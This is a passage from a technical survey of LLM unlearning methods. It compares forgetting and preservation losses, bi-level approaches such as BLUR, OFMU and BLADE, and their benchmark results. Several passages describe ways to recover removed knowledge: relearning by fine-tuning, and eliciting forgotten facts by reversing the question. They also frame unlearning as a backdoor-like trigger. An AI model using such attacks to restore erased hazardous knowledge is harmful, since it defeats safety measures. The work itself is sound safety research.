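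A developer can instead keep the model's outputs close to those of the original. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, summed over every word v in the vocabulary:

KL = Σ p(v|x) log[p(v|x)/p₀(v|x)]

The KL divergence between the new model's predictions and the original's is zero when the two are identical. Computing it requires the original model's predictions, and minimising it preserves the original's mistakes along with its knowledge. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) weights the divergence by the new model's probabilities, which gives rare words little protection. If the original gave a word a probability of 1% and the new model never produces it, the divergence rises by only about 0.01. The squared difference between log probabilities, which *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues,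 2025) also tests, penalises the loss of such a word heavily.

A third option is to penalise changes to the network's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for every word and passes to the next layer. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) penalises ‖z − z₀‖² on retain text, where z and z₀ are the new and original hidden states at one chosen layer. Identical hidden states at that layer guarantee identical outputs only if training leaves the later layers unchanged.

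Entesari and colleagues only cap the retain loss:

minimise the forgetting loss, subject to L ≤ (1 + a)L₀

Here L₀ is the original model's retain loss and a is the tolerated increase. A multiplier on the retain loss grows while the model exceeds this budget and shrinks while the model stays within it. Once the multiplier reaches zero, the retain loss has no effect on training until the model exceeds the budget again.

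A cap on the average loss still allows severe damage to a few answers. If the average loss is 1 and the budget is 1.1, the loss on one answer in a hundred can rise by 10, which divides that answer's probability by about 22,000. Budgets can also be loose. On two of their three families of benchmarks, Toufikuzzaman and colleagues set the budget at 3.2 times the model's average retain loss. A model that typically gave the right next word a probability of 0.8 could fall to 0.49 and stay within that budget. On the third family, they set the budget at 0.85 times the average, which requires the loss to fall.

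### What the retain set misses

A developer can evaluate preservation losses only on examples in the retain set. If none of those examples involves writing Portuguese, no gradient directly protects that ability, and it survives only to the extent that it shares weights with abilities the set covers. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the forget and retain sets as asymmetric, because a developer can list the facts to forget but not everything else the model knows.

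They tested the consequences by removing facts about the 1986 Challenger disaster from a Llama model with about three billion weights. Their retain data covered related topics but never used the word "Challenger". They then asked harmless questions containing words from the forget set, such as one about the depth of the Challenger Deep, part of an ocean trench. The original model answered 70% of them correctly. Accuracy was 42% after gradient ascent with retain cross-entropy, 58% after negative preference optimisation (NPO), a gentler relative of gradient ascent, and 56% after RMU. On facts about the space shuttle unrelated to the disaster, accuracy fell from 44% to 16% with NPO and to zero with gradient ascent and RMU. Yet general knowledge scores fell only from 86% to 85% with NPO and 84% with RMU, so a standard test of overall ability would have missed the damage.

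Methods that matched the original model's outputs or hidden states lost less than methods that used cross-entropy on retain data. The methods also differed in their forgetting losses, so the gap may not be due to the retain losses alone. Still, the result agrees with *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which singles out KL divergence as a promising retain term.

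Better data helped more. Average retain accuracy after gradient ascent with cross-entropy rose from 24% to 45% when Peleg and colleagues added other facts about the shuttle and harmless questions that shared words or sentence patterns with the forget set. The original model scored 51%. Five of the six methods improved. The sixth, NPO, lost one point but forgot much more than before.

Dang and colleagues found a similar weakness using multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering many school and university subjects. They replaced one wrong option in each question with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in their forget set on hazardous biology. Relative to the original model, accuracy fell by an average of 23.3% for RMU and two variants, and by 43.3% for six methods based on preference training. The choice of retain loss made no consistent difference. With NPO, accuracy fell more for the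 KL version than for the squared-difference version (50.9% against 27.8%), but with another preference method it fell less for the KL version (31.8% against 58.4%).

Dang and colleagues explain that unlearning works like a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. Training ties the words of the forget set to disrupted hidden states, and those words then cause disruption wherever they appear. To weaken this link, they added random noise to the hidden states that the model had to reproduce on retain text. Without a larger retain set, this recovered on average 66.3% of the lost accuracy for the RMU group and 51.7% for the preference group.

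### Forgetting losses

Gradient ascent minimises log p(y|x), the negative of cross-entropy, on the forget set. This loss has no minimum, because log p falls without limit as p approaches zero. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), concludes that the method starts a new path rather than retracing the original training backwards, which leaves the underlying representations largely intact.

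NPO adapts a method that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers. Zhang, Lin and colleagues kept only the worse answer, which is the one to forget:

L = (2/b) log(1 + q^b), where q = p(y|x)/p₀(y|x)

This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

w = 2q^b/(1 + q^b)

The setting b controls how quickly the weight falls as the answer becomes less likely. As b approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

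Neither gradient ascent with cross-entropy nor NPO specifies what the model should produce in place of the forgotten answer. After Peleg and colleagues removed four topics in succession, gradient ascent produced gibberish on 84% of forget-set questions and NPO on 25%. Some outputs included harmful made-up claims about a real person. Peleg and colleagues' own method, which trains the model towards a fixed refusal, produced no gibberish.

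Entropy maximisation specifies a target too, namely complete uncertainty. The entropy of a prediction is

H = −Σ p(v|x) log p(v|x)

and it reaches its maximum, log V, when all V words in the vocabulary are equally likely. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) proposed maximising it for every next word in the forget set. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) calls this prohibitively expensive over a full vocabulary and restricts it to the highest-scoring words. That seems overstated, since a model computes a logit for every word anyway, and Toufikuzzaman and colleagues used full-vocabulary entropy on a single graphics card.

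Their clamped version counts only the shortfall from a target:

L = max(0, τ log V − H)

With τ = 0.7, a word contributes nothing to the loss or its gradient once the entropy of its prediction reaches 70% of the maximum.

RMU acts on hidden states instead of probabilities. On forget text, it minimises ‖z − cu‖², where z is the hidden state, u is a random direction drawn once and c sets how far away the target is. The gradient shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance. Dang and colleagues argue that minimising this loss amounts to raising the prediction loss, because small random shifts in a hidden state raise the prediction loss on average if that loss curves upwards. The argument fits RMU only loosely, because it assumes small random shifts, whereas RMU moves the hidden states of all forget text towards one fixed target that may be far away.

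### How the push changes as the answer fades

Suppose the answer is a single word to which the original model gave a probability of 0.9, and the other 31,999 words in the vocabulary share the remaining probability equally. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes down the answer's logit as the answer's probability falls. The losses have different scales, so the values are best compared within a row.

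| Forgetting loss | q = 1 (p = 0.9) | q = 0.1 (p = 0.09) | q = 0.01 (p = 0.009) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| NPO, b = 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| NPO, b = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Entropy | 1.13 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Clamped entropy, τ = 0.7 | 1.13 | 0 | 0 |

Gradient ascent pushes weakly on a well-memorised answer and most strongly once the answer's probability, p, is close to zero. Wang and colleagues attribute its excesses to a factor of 1/p in the gradient, which grows without limit as p falls, while Zhang, Lin and colleagues describe a push of constant size. Both descriptions are correct, because the factor 1/p multiplies the gradient of p, which shrinks in proportion to p. For the answer's logit, the product is 1 − p, which is close to 1 when p is small. If the gradient with respect to the weights explodes, as Entesari and colleagues report that it often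 does, the logits must have become more sensitive to the weights.

In a simplified model, Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that the constant push of gradient ascent moves the weights away from their original values in proportion to the number of steps. With NPO, the distance grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Wang and colleagues compared gradients on TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of invented authors, to estimate how each step affects the forget set and the retained data. With gradient ascent, the harm to retained data was about as large as the effect on the forget set, or larger. They reduced this harm by multiplying each word's term in the loss by a power of the word's current probability p, which offsets the factor 1/p in the gradient. They liken the effect to stopping training early.

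How quickly the NPO weight falls depends strongly on b. With b = 1, it falls from 1 to 0.18 and then 0.02 across the three columns. With b = 0.1, which Toufikuzzaman and colleagues used for their NPO baseline, it falls only to 0.89 and then 0.77, and would reach 0.02 only at q = 10⁻²⁰.

That is less extreme than it sounds, because q compares the probabilities of whole answers. For an answer of 50 words, q = 10⁻²⁰ means that each word's probability has fallen to about 40% of its original value. With b = 1, the weight for the same answer would drop to 0.02 once each word's probability had fallen to 91% of its original value, so forgetting would nearly stop soon after it began. *GRU* (2025) warns that NPO's weaker push can leave forgetting inadequate, and long answers with a large b are an obvious case. *CALIBURN* (2026) notes another limitation, that NPO gives every word in an answer the same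 weight. The only secret in a long sentence may be one name, but that name's weight depends on all the other words too. SimNPO, a variant that *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) uses as a baseline, removes the reference to the original model and adjusts for length.

Clamped entropy stops completely when the entropy of the whole distribution reaches a target, whatever the answer's probability is at that point. With a vocabulary of 32,000 words and τ = 0.7, the target equals the entropy of an even spread over about 1,400 words. In the example, the prediction reaches it when the answer's probability has fallen from 0.9 to 0.36. The answer is then still far more likely than any other word, so a model that always picks the most likely word would still give it. This is the worst case the clamp allows. On TOFU, Toufikuzzaman and colleagues measured average probabilities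 of 0.015 or less for forgotten answers, so training went well beyond this worst case.

### Why boundedness matters more in a nested problem

A developer who minimises a single sum of losses can stop early if the sum has no minimum. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues used gradient ascent to make a model forget 1% of the fictitious authors in the TOFU dataset, forgetting was best at the sixth step and then deteriorated sharply, even with a retain loss. The best stopping point varied unpredictably between tasks, but a developer could still search for it. In a nested problem, however, one level depends on the solution of the other, so that solution must exist.

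If forgetting is the inner problem and uses gradient ascent, the inner loss can fall to minus infinity, so there are no minimisers for the outer level to choose among. Value-function methods also fail, because they penalise the gap between a model's inner loss and the lowest possible value, and that gap is infinite for every model. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues observe that normalisation and finite-precision arithmetic keep logits bounded in practice. That would give the loss a lowest value, but a model trained to reach it would be of no use to the outer level.

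The inner loss needs a minimum that the model can reach, as well as a lower bound. NPO's loss is never negative, but it reaches zero only if the answer's probability is exactly zero, which finite logits cannot produce. Reisizadeh and colleagues, who use NPO in the inner problem, therefore accept a point where the inner gradient is zero when the exact minimum cannot be reached. Clamped entropy reaches its minimum whenever all forget-set predictions are uncertain enough. If the model can satisfy that condition in many ways, the outer level can select among them.

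If forgetting is the outer problem, the inner problem has to repair the damage after each forgetting step. A quadratic retain loss, like the one used earlier for the attacker, shows what a constant push does. Let each forgetting step move a weight by s, and let r be the fraction of any displacement that survives the repair. After many rounds, the displacement left after repair settles at

s · r/(1 − r)

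With three repair steps, r is 0.729 in the steep direction and 0.997 in the flat one, so the displacement settles at 2.7s and 333s respectively. Although the flat direction has only a hundredth of the curvature, it adds about 150 times as much to the retain loss. If the forgetting loss stops adding displacement, the same repair gradually removes what has built up in both directions.

Having a stopping point matters more here than having a limit on the gradient's size. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues prove such a limit for clamped entropy, assuming that the logits cannot change too fast as the weights change. Under that assumption, gradient ascent has an even tighter limit, because its gradient with respect to the logits never exceeds √2 in length, but it has no point at which the push ends. When they tested other forgetting losses in the same nested structure, gradient ascent destroyed retained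 knowledge, while NPO failed because it caused hardly any forgetting.

If the preservation loss compares the model with the original, the imbalance is greatest at the start of training, when the two are identical. The preservation gradient is then zero, and it stays zero until forgetting has done some damage. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) reports that gradient ascent tends to dominate the updates even with a cross-entropy term on retain data. Peleg and colleagues rescale the forgetting gradient to match the size of the retain gradient. This corrects the imbalance at each step, but an unbounded loss would still have no minimum.

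A loss can have a well-defined minimum and still fail to produce the intended result. RMU's loss has an attainable target, but after Peleg and colleagues used it to make a model unlearn the Challenger disaster, they could still elicit 96% of the facts by stating a fact and asking for the event, compared with only 8% by asking about the facts directly. They got these results with their improved training data, which included both kinds of question.

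### The attacker's loss

An attacker lowers the same cross-entropy that the developer raises by gradient ascent during unlearning. This loss cannot fall below zero, so the attacker avoids the developer's problem of an objective with no minimum. The attacker's upward push on the answer's logit is 1 − p, where p is the answer's probability. The push is 0.99 when unlearning has reduced p to 0.009, and it drops to 0.1 once p is back at 0.9. The training signal is therefore strongest where the developer has suppressed the answer most, and after release no forgetting loss opposes it.

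It is unclear whether stronger unlearning before an attack would help. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues found that their unlearned models were vulnerable to relearning attacks, and they suspect that training removes just enough of the forget data's traces, with no safety margin. But Entesari and colleagues argue that excessive forgetting is uneven and makes relearning easier. None of the forgetting losses above includes the attacker's training steps, so a low loss does not measure how quickly the model would relearn the knowledge. Tamper-resistance training does include these steps, and Tamirisa and colleagues used entropy instead of negated cross-entropy in that training.

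## Forgetting as the inner problem

A developer who has picked a forgetting loss and a preservation loss still has to decide which takes precedence. Two methods published in 2026, BLUR (Reisizadeh and colleagues, EACL) and OFMU (Asif and Amiri, ICLR), put forgetting in the inner problem, so that the preservation loss only selects among models that have already forgotten. Both teams give nearly the same reasons for this order: forgetting matters more than retention, the two losses conflict, and a weighted sum cannot put forgetting first.

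### The argument for strict priority

Both papers start from the premise that incomplete forgetting is unacceptable but some loss of general ability is tolerable. Asif and Amiri add that a model's other abilities are irrelevant to safety if it has not unlearned the harmful content.

This supports a minimum standard of forgetting better than it supports strict priority. Under strict priority, no gain in usefulness can justify any rise in the forget loss. Reisizadeh and colleagues cite privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, but erasing a person's data is not the same as minimising a particular loss. Researchers usually treat a model retrained from scratch without the forget set as the ideal, and such a model can still answer some questions about the missing material. On MUSE-News, a benchmark built from news articles, the original model scores 63.9 out of 100 on questions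 about the articles to be forgotten, and the retrained model still scores 33.1.

Precedence matters only if the losses conflict. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested this by training the language model Llama-2-7B to unlearn MUSE-News with a weighted sum of NPO and retain cross-entropy. At each step they computed the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they are opposed. The cosine was negative for most of the run, so a step that lowers one loss tends to raise the other. The pattern held at all four weightings of the two losses they tried, and when they replaced NPO with gradient ascent.

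The remaining claim is that no fixed weight can put forgetting first. The training evidence for this is that the combined step constantly switches between the two losses, which is weak support. Reisizadeh and colleagues multiplied the retain loss by weights from 0.5 to 2, so the forget loss never counted for more than twice as much as the retain loss. We can infer little from those runs about what would happen if the forget loss counted for 100 times as much.

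### When a weighted sum reaches the same answer

Reisizadeh and colleagues base a claim about every weight λ on their one-number example, in which the outer loss is (θ − 2)² and the inner loss is |θ − 1| + |θ + 1|. They state that a very large weight λ on the inner loss forces the sum's solution to be any value between −1 and 1. But the inner loss is constant on that interval, so the sum is lowest where the outer loss is lowest, at θ = 1, which is the bi-level solution. Any weight of at least 1 is enough, because just to the right of 1 the weighted inner loss rises at a rate of 2λ, while the outer loss falls at a rate just under 2.

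*Penalty-based Methods for Simple Bilevel Optimization under Hölderian Error Bounds* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for convex inner losses, which never curve downwards. If the inner loss rises at least in proportion to the distance from its set of minimisers, a finite weight makes the two formulations equivalent. Any weight is sufficient if it exceeds the steepest slope of the outer loss on that set divided by the rate at which the inner loss rises outside it. In the example, this bound is 6/2 = 3. The true threshold of 1 is lower because only the slope at θ = 1 matters.

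A smooth inner loss, such as the squared distance to the interval, always leaves a gap from the bi-level answer. Here the gap is 1/(1 + λ), so getting within 0.01 requires a weight λ of 99, and getting within 0.001 requires 999. Chen and colleagues' theorem gives only an approximate guarantee in this case, and the weight must grow in inverse proportion to the permitted error.

Large weights also slow training. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024), which studies strictly ordered objectives, notes that a sum with a large weight becomes ill-conditioned, and that in general no finite weight reproduces a strict order everywhere. It therefore alternates training steps with increases in the weight. In the smooth example with λ = 99, the total curvature is 100 times that of the outer loss alone. A learning rate small enough for that curvature would make very slow progress in any other direction that only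 the retain loss controls.

Whether a developer needs the bi-level form therefore depends on the shape of the forget loss at the edge of its minimising set. Clamped entropy has a corner where a prediction reaches its target, so a moderate fixed weight on the loss may be enough to hold the model there. NPO is smooth and has no attainable minimum, so a larger weight always pushes the model further. Neither loss is convex in a neural network's parameters, so Chen and colleagues' theorem does not apply to either.

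Strict priority also has a weakness: it can greatly worsen the outer loss for a tiny improvement in the inner loss. If 0.001θ is added to the inner loss in the example, the only minimiser is −1, where the outer loss is 9 instead of 1. The bi-level form thus raises the retain loss ninefold to lower the forget loss by 0.002, whereas the minimiser of the weighted sum stays at 1 for every weight from about 1 to 2,000. A solver that minimised the new inner loss only to within 0.002 could also stop at 1, far from the true bi-level answer. *Lexicographic Optimization* (2024) proves a similar result for a related ordered problem, where solving each stage only approximately can give an output far from the true optimum, however small the error. Forget losses estimated from a few hundred examples contain errors much larger than 0.002, and a developer is unlikely to want such small differences to decide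 how much ability the model keeps.

### How BLUR combines the gradients

BLUR does not solve the inner problem before turning to the outer one. It takes a single step at a time, built so that the retain gradient cannot cancel progress on forgetting. Write g for the gradient of the forget loss and r for the gradient of the retain loss. The weights move against

u = γg + r − (g·r/‖g‖²) g

The last term removes r's component along g, leaving only the part perpendicular to g. The method then adds the forget gradient, scaled by γ. Since g·u = γ‖g‖², a small enough step always lowers the forget loss, by an amount that does not depend on the retain loss.

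Suppose that the forget gradient is g = (1, 0) and the retain gradient is r = (−2, 1). Their equally weighted sum is (−1, 1), and a step against it raises the forget loss. With γ = 1, BLUR's direction is u = (1, 1), and a step against it lowers the forget loss but raises the retain loss, because r·u = −1. With γ = 0.25, the direction is (0.25, 1), and both losses fall. The strength γ thus acts much like the weight in a sum, except that no choice of γ can make the forget loss rise to first order.

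Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that the average squared length of the forget gradient over T steps shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. For the average squared length of u, the rate is T^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps. The proof assumes that both losses and both gradients are bounded. Gradient ascent violates this assumption because its loss falls without limit. NPO's loss is bounded, but the retain cross-entropy used with it grows without limit as a correct answer's probability approaches zero. The theorem also requires exact gradients, as Ahmadi, Cao and colleagues point out in *Stochastic Dynamic Barrier Perturbed Gradient Methods for Nonconvex Simple Bilevel Optimization*. BLUR's experiments used estimates from batches of 4 to 32 examples.

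### Why a finite multiplier fails

A more basic difficulty concerns what the theorem counts as a solution. Reisizadeh and colleagues look for a point that satisfies two conditions, with ζ as a multiplier:

r + ζg = 0 and g = 0

If ζ is finite, the condition g = 0 makes ζg zero, so r must also be zero. The model would then have to be at a stationary point of both losses, with no trade-off between them. In the smooth example, these conditions exclude the correct solution, θ = 1. The forget gradient there is 0 and the retain gradient is −2, so no finite ζ can balance them. At a nearby point 1 + δ, the gradients are 2δ and −2 + 2δ, so the multiplier that balances them is about 1/δ, which grows without limit as θ approaches 1.

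The proof avoids this by letting the multiplier change at every step. BLUR's update can be written as r + ζg with ζ = γ − g·r/‖g‖², and the theorem shows that this sum becomes small. It does not show that ζ converges, and the method can stop at the wrong point while still satisfying the theorem.

In the smooth example, θ has only one dimension, so r lies entirely along g. The projection therefore removes all of r and leaves u = γg, which makes BLUR plain gradient descent on the forget loss. If θ starts at −3 and the learning rate times γ is 0.1, the distance to −1 shrinks by a fifth at each step, and θ is within 0.03 of −1 after 20 steps. The forget gradient and the update both go to zero, as the theorem requires. But the retain loss there is about 9, and moving on to θ = 1 would have reduced it to 1 without increasing the forget loss. The formula also divides by zero at θ = −1.

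This happens because BLUR removes the retain gradient's component along g even when the two gradients agree. Between −3 and −1, both losses fall as θ increases, and the multiplier that cancels the retain gradient is negative over most of this range. *On the Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Nonconvex Simple Bilevel Optimization* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used dynamic barrier gradient descent, an older method whose multiplier has almost the same formula but is set to zero whenever it would be negative. Started at −3 with γ = 1, this method follows the retain gradient past −1 and across the interval. If θ overshoots 1, the multiplier becomes positive and brings θ back.

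Cao and colleagues' definition of an approximate solution also separates the two points. It requires the forget gradient to be small and r + ζg to be small for some multiplier ζ ≥ 0, which can be of any size. Points just to the right of 1 qualify with a large multiplier. Points near −1 do not qualify, because the retain gradient there is about −6 and the forget gradient is also negative, so adding any positive multiple of it moves the sum further from zero.

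In a network with billions of weights, the projection removes only one direction, so BLUR keeps nearly all its freedom to improve retention. With small steps, it moves along the edge of the region where the forget loss is lowest and settles at a good point on that edge. However, it cannot use the region's interior, which a forget loss with a wide flat region, such as clamped entropy, was meant to make available to the outer problem.

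Small batches make a growing multiplier harder to handle. Ahmadi and colleagues show that its size can grow as 1/‖g‖, so noise in g matters most near the end of training. Cortild, Staudigl and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization*, show that a batch estimate of g can be close to zero even when the true gradient is large, so the formula can give a huge multiplier far from any solution. Both groups add a small constant to the denominator. Ahmadi and colleagues' fast guarantee assumes that training rarely enters the region where g is small and opposed to r, which nobody can check in advance. Without that assumption, their basic method needs about 1,000 times as many forget-gradient samples when the permitted squared error is halved. Cortild and colleagues reduce this factor to 128 by changing one term in the numerator, but their method did no better than the earlier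 ones on a two-dimensional test problem.

Even a successful run guarantees less than the bi-level form suggests. Cortild and colleagues stress that, for non-convex losses, a small inner gradient does not in general mean the model is near a minimiser. Ahmadi and colleagues tested their methods on TOFU and MUSE-News, with NPO as the inner objective and cross-entropy as the outer one. Small batches reduced the squared gradient measures faster per example than large or full batches. The comparison tracked only those measures, so it does not show whether the models forgot more or stayed more useful.

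### What BLUR achieved

The cleanest test of BLUR's update changes only how the losses are combined. Reisizadeh and colleagues ran this test on Zephyr-7B, another seven-billion-weight model, and measured forgetting with WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Lower WMDP accuracy means better forgetting, and guessing gives 25%.

| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
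|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% |
| RMU, weighted sum | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% |
| RMU losses with BLUR | 26.9% | 26.6% | 57.0% |
| NPO, weighted sum | 42.5% | 28.3% | 40.0% |
| NPO loss with BLUR | 27.6% | 26.5% | 48.4% |

BLUR improved forgetting with both pairs of losses. With NPO, it also recovered eight points of general knowledge, though the model still lost nearly ten. The choice of losses mattered at least as much for retention as the use of BLUR, since RMU without BLUR kept far more general knowledge than NPO with it.

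The "priority" given to forgetting has little to do with the size of the forgetting step. In the RMU version, γ was 0.00125, so the forget gradient had 1/800 of the retain gradient's weight. In ordinary RMU, the ratio was 1 to 1,200. The two runs therefore balanced the losses similarly, and the projection may well explain the better forgetting. But their learning rates were very different, so the comparison does not completely isolate the projection's effect.

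On MUSE-News, BLUR with NPO reduced knowledge of the forget set to 29.0, compared with 43.9 for ordinary NPO. It scored 46.7 on the retain set, compared with 37.5 for NPO and 55.2 for the original model. Part of the gain over NPO may come from tuning, because BLUR used a learning rate 2.5 times as high. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that at the lower rate, BLUR could not both forget enough and preserve utility. NGDiff, a method that normalises the two gradients before combining them, is a fairer comparison because it used the same higher rate. It scored 35.7 on the forget set and 41.8 on the retain set, so BLUR still did better on both.

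During training with BLUR, the model first lost its ability to reproduce the articles word for word, and its knowledge of the retain set then rose gradually. The trained model still answered questions about the forgotten material rather than refusing. When asked who had defended a plan for trials without juries in Scotland, the model trained with ordinary NPO still named the First Minister, Humza Yousaf, while the BLUR model answered "100% of lawyers surveyed".

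The privacy results on MUSE-News show the problem with minimising a forget loss instead of matching a retrained model. The benchmark measures whether an observer could tell that the model had ever trained on the forget set, and the ideal score is 0. The original model scored −99.8 and BLUR scored 109.5, about as far from the ideal in the opposite direction. NPO and NGDiff had similar results. BLUR also scored 0 for reproducing the articles' text, whereas the retrained model scored 20.8. Even that 0 may be too favourable. *Leak@k* (2025) points out that most unlearning evaluations use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next word, whereas a user who samples many answers has many chances to get a forgotten one.

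On MUSE-Books, which uses the Harry Potter novels, BLUR and the five other unlearning methods all scored zero on knowledge of the forget set. BLUR kept the most knowledge of the retain set, scoring 52.7 to the 49.3 of the next best method, SimNPO, but the original model had scored 66.9. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, who make preservation the inner problem, later reported less favourable results for BLUR.

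### OFMU's ascent and penalty

Asif and Amiri take the ordinary prediction loss on the forget set, L_f, and maximise it, with an added term for the angle between the gradients. Their inner problem is to maximise

Φ(θ) = L_f(θ) − β cos(∇L_f, ∇L_r)

where L_r is the retain loss. Because this method raises L_f, a conflict now means that the two gradients point the same way: a step that damages forget-set predictions then damages retained ones too. Asif and Amiri describe the extra term as decorrelating the gradients, but it goes further than that. The cosine can fall below zero to −1, and Φ keeps rising as it does. At −1, raising the forget loss would lower the retain loss.

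Solving this inner problem fully before each outer step would take too long, so OFMU replaces the constraint with a penalty. The outer loss becomes

L_r(θ) + ρ‖∇Φ(θ)‖²

Training alternates between two loops. The inner loop takes five gradient ascent steps on Φ from the current weights. The outer loop then takes one descent step on the penalised retain loss from the resulting weights. The penalty weight ρ starts at 0.3 and grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 after each outer step.

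Φ already contains gradients, so differentiating the penalty requires a Hessian-vector product that involves third derivatives of the losses. On TOFU with a seven-billion-parameter model, an OFMU step took 2.85 times as long as a gradient ascent step, or 4.22 times as long with ten inner steps.

### What the penalty rewards

A squared gradient is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum. Training on the forget data has already brought the model close to a minimum of L_f, so the penalty, leaving aside the cosine term, is small before unlearning starts. The model that memorised the data therefore nearly satisfies the condition meant to enforce forgetting.

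For a single-word answer to which the model gives probability p, the penalty pushes the model towards remembering the answer whenever p is between 0 and 1. The gradient of L_f with respect to the answer's logit has size 1 − p, so the penalty is ρ(1 − p)². This is zero when the model is certain of the answer and largest when p is 0. A descent step on the penalty raises the logit in proportion to 2ρp(1 − p)², which is positive for all values of p in between.

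The ascent loop has to overcome this. At p = 1/3, five plain ascent steps lower the logit by about 3.3 times the learning rate, and one penalty step at the same learning rate raises it by 0.3ρ times that rate. Ascent is much stronger at first, when ρ is 0.3, but ρ grows by half with each outer step, so the penalty becomes stronger after nine outer steps, or after 17 if p has already fallen to 0.01. The optimiser that Asif and Amiri used rescales gradients, which would change these numbers but not the direction of the push.

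A real network acts on logits only through its weights, so the gradient also vanishes if the logits barely respond to any change in the weights. The network can then forget and still have a small penalty, but the penalty does not steer training towards such a point instead of back to the original one. Asif and Amiri acknowledge that a stationary point may be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle. They rely on the ascent loop to bias the method towards maxima, and therefore to produce the forgetting.

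Their experiments give mixed evidence on how much the penalty helps. They removed one component at a time while unlearning 5% of TOFU from Llama-2-7B. Forget quality was 0.38 for the full method, 0.33 without the penalty and 0.36 without the cosine term, and utility hardly changed. In a second experiment, on CIFAR-10, they varied ρ and the number of ascent steps. More ascent steps increased forgetting at every setting, while a large ρ limited it, as the calculation above predicts.

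The theoretical guarantees are inconclusive. One result shows that, as ρ grows without limit, the minimisers of the penalised loss approach points where ∇Φ = 0, which include points where the model remembers everything. Another gives a convergence rate for the ascent loop, assuming that Φ is convex. But a convex function defined for all weights has no maximum unless it is constant, and the proof uses an inequality that holds for concave functions. For the non-convex case, Asif and Amiri state that the squared gradient of the penalised loss falls as both loops lengthen, up to a term for gradient noise. However, their derivation ends with an extra constant, twice the squared upper bound on the retain gradient. More training does not reduce this constant, so the bound does not establish convergence.

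### What OFMU achieved

On TOFU, OFMU's advantage lies mainly in utility. With Llama-2-7B and 5% of the authors to forget, OFMU had a utility of 0.65, against 0.53 for NPO and 0.63 for the original model, and a forget quality of 0.14, against 0.09 for NPO. With 10% to forget, both methods had a forget quality of 0.42, but OFMU kept more utility (0.61 against 0.54). In the component experiment above, which used the same model and forget set size, the full method had a forget quality of 0.38 and a utility of 0.54. The gap between these two sets of results for OFMU is larger than most of the differences between methods.

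Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set. A very small value shows that the two models behave differently. Values of 0.4 and 0.8 both mean that the test found no clear difference, so a model that scores 0.8 has not necessarily forgotten more than one that scores 0.4.

Both groups tested the same one-billion-weight model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on the same TOFU tasks. Each cell below gives forget quality and then utility.

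| Task and method | Reisizadeh and colleagues | Asif and Amiri |
|---|---|---|
| Forget 5%: NPO | 0.40 / 0.47 | 0.14 / 0.46 |
| Forget 5%: SimNPO | 0.068 / 0.57 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ / 0.58 |
| Forget 5%: own method | 0.80 / 0.52 | 0.15 / 0.61 |
| Forget 10%: NPO | 0.08 / 0.51 | 0.02 / 0.46 |
| Forget 10%: SimNPO | 0.005 / 0.58 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰³ / 0.54 |
| Forget 10%: own method | 0.91 / 0.55 | 0.41 / 0.60 |

BLUR and OFMU can't safely be ranked from their published scores because the two papers' settings differ too much. SimNPO passed the usual 5% threshold on the smaller task in one paper and failed it by about 98 orders of magnitude in the other. Compared directly, the published scores show BLUR forgetting better and OFMU retaining more.

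The WMDP results are even harder to compare. Asif and Amiri report that OFMU reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy to 27.2% on biology and 29.6% on cybersecurity, slightly lower than RMU on both, and that the model still scored 74.6% on MMLU. Reisizadeh and colleagues measured only 58.1% on MMLU for the same model before any unlearning. Unlearning should not raise MMLU accuracy by 16 points, and Asif and Amiri do not explain how their measurement differed.

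## Preservation as the inner problem

BLUR and OFMU put forgetting first. BLADE, the method of Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, puts preservation in the inner problem instead. How much the order matters depends on whether a model can meet both aims at once.

### When the order matters

Suppose a model has a single weight t, with a retain loss of (t − 1)² and a forget loss of (t + 1)². Each loss has only one minimiser, so the inner problem alone determines t. If the inner problem minimises the retain loss, t is 1 and the forget loss is 4. If it minimises the forget loss instead, t is −1 and the retain loss is 4.

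The developer can compromise by setting a budget for the retain loss. With a budget of 0.25, t can fall to 0.5, where the forget loss is 2.25. Raising the budget from 0 to 4 moves the solution from t = 1 to t = −1, so the two strict orders correspond to budgets of 0 and 4.

The developer can instead set a required level of forgetting, as *SAUL* does (Choi, Yang and Park, 2026). The method minimises the retain loss subject to that requirement, and can switch off the forgetting steps once the model keeps meeting it. In the example, requiring a forget loss of at most 2.25 gives t = 0.5 again. The two kinds of limit can therefore lead to the same model, but one has the developer specify in advance how much damage to accept, and the other how much forgetting is enough. A legal duty to erase data seems to call for the second.

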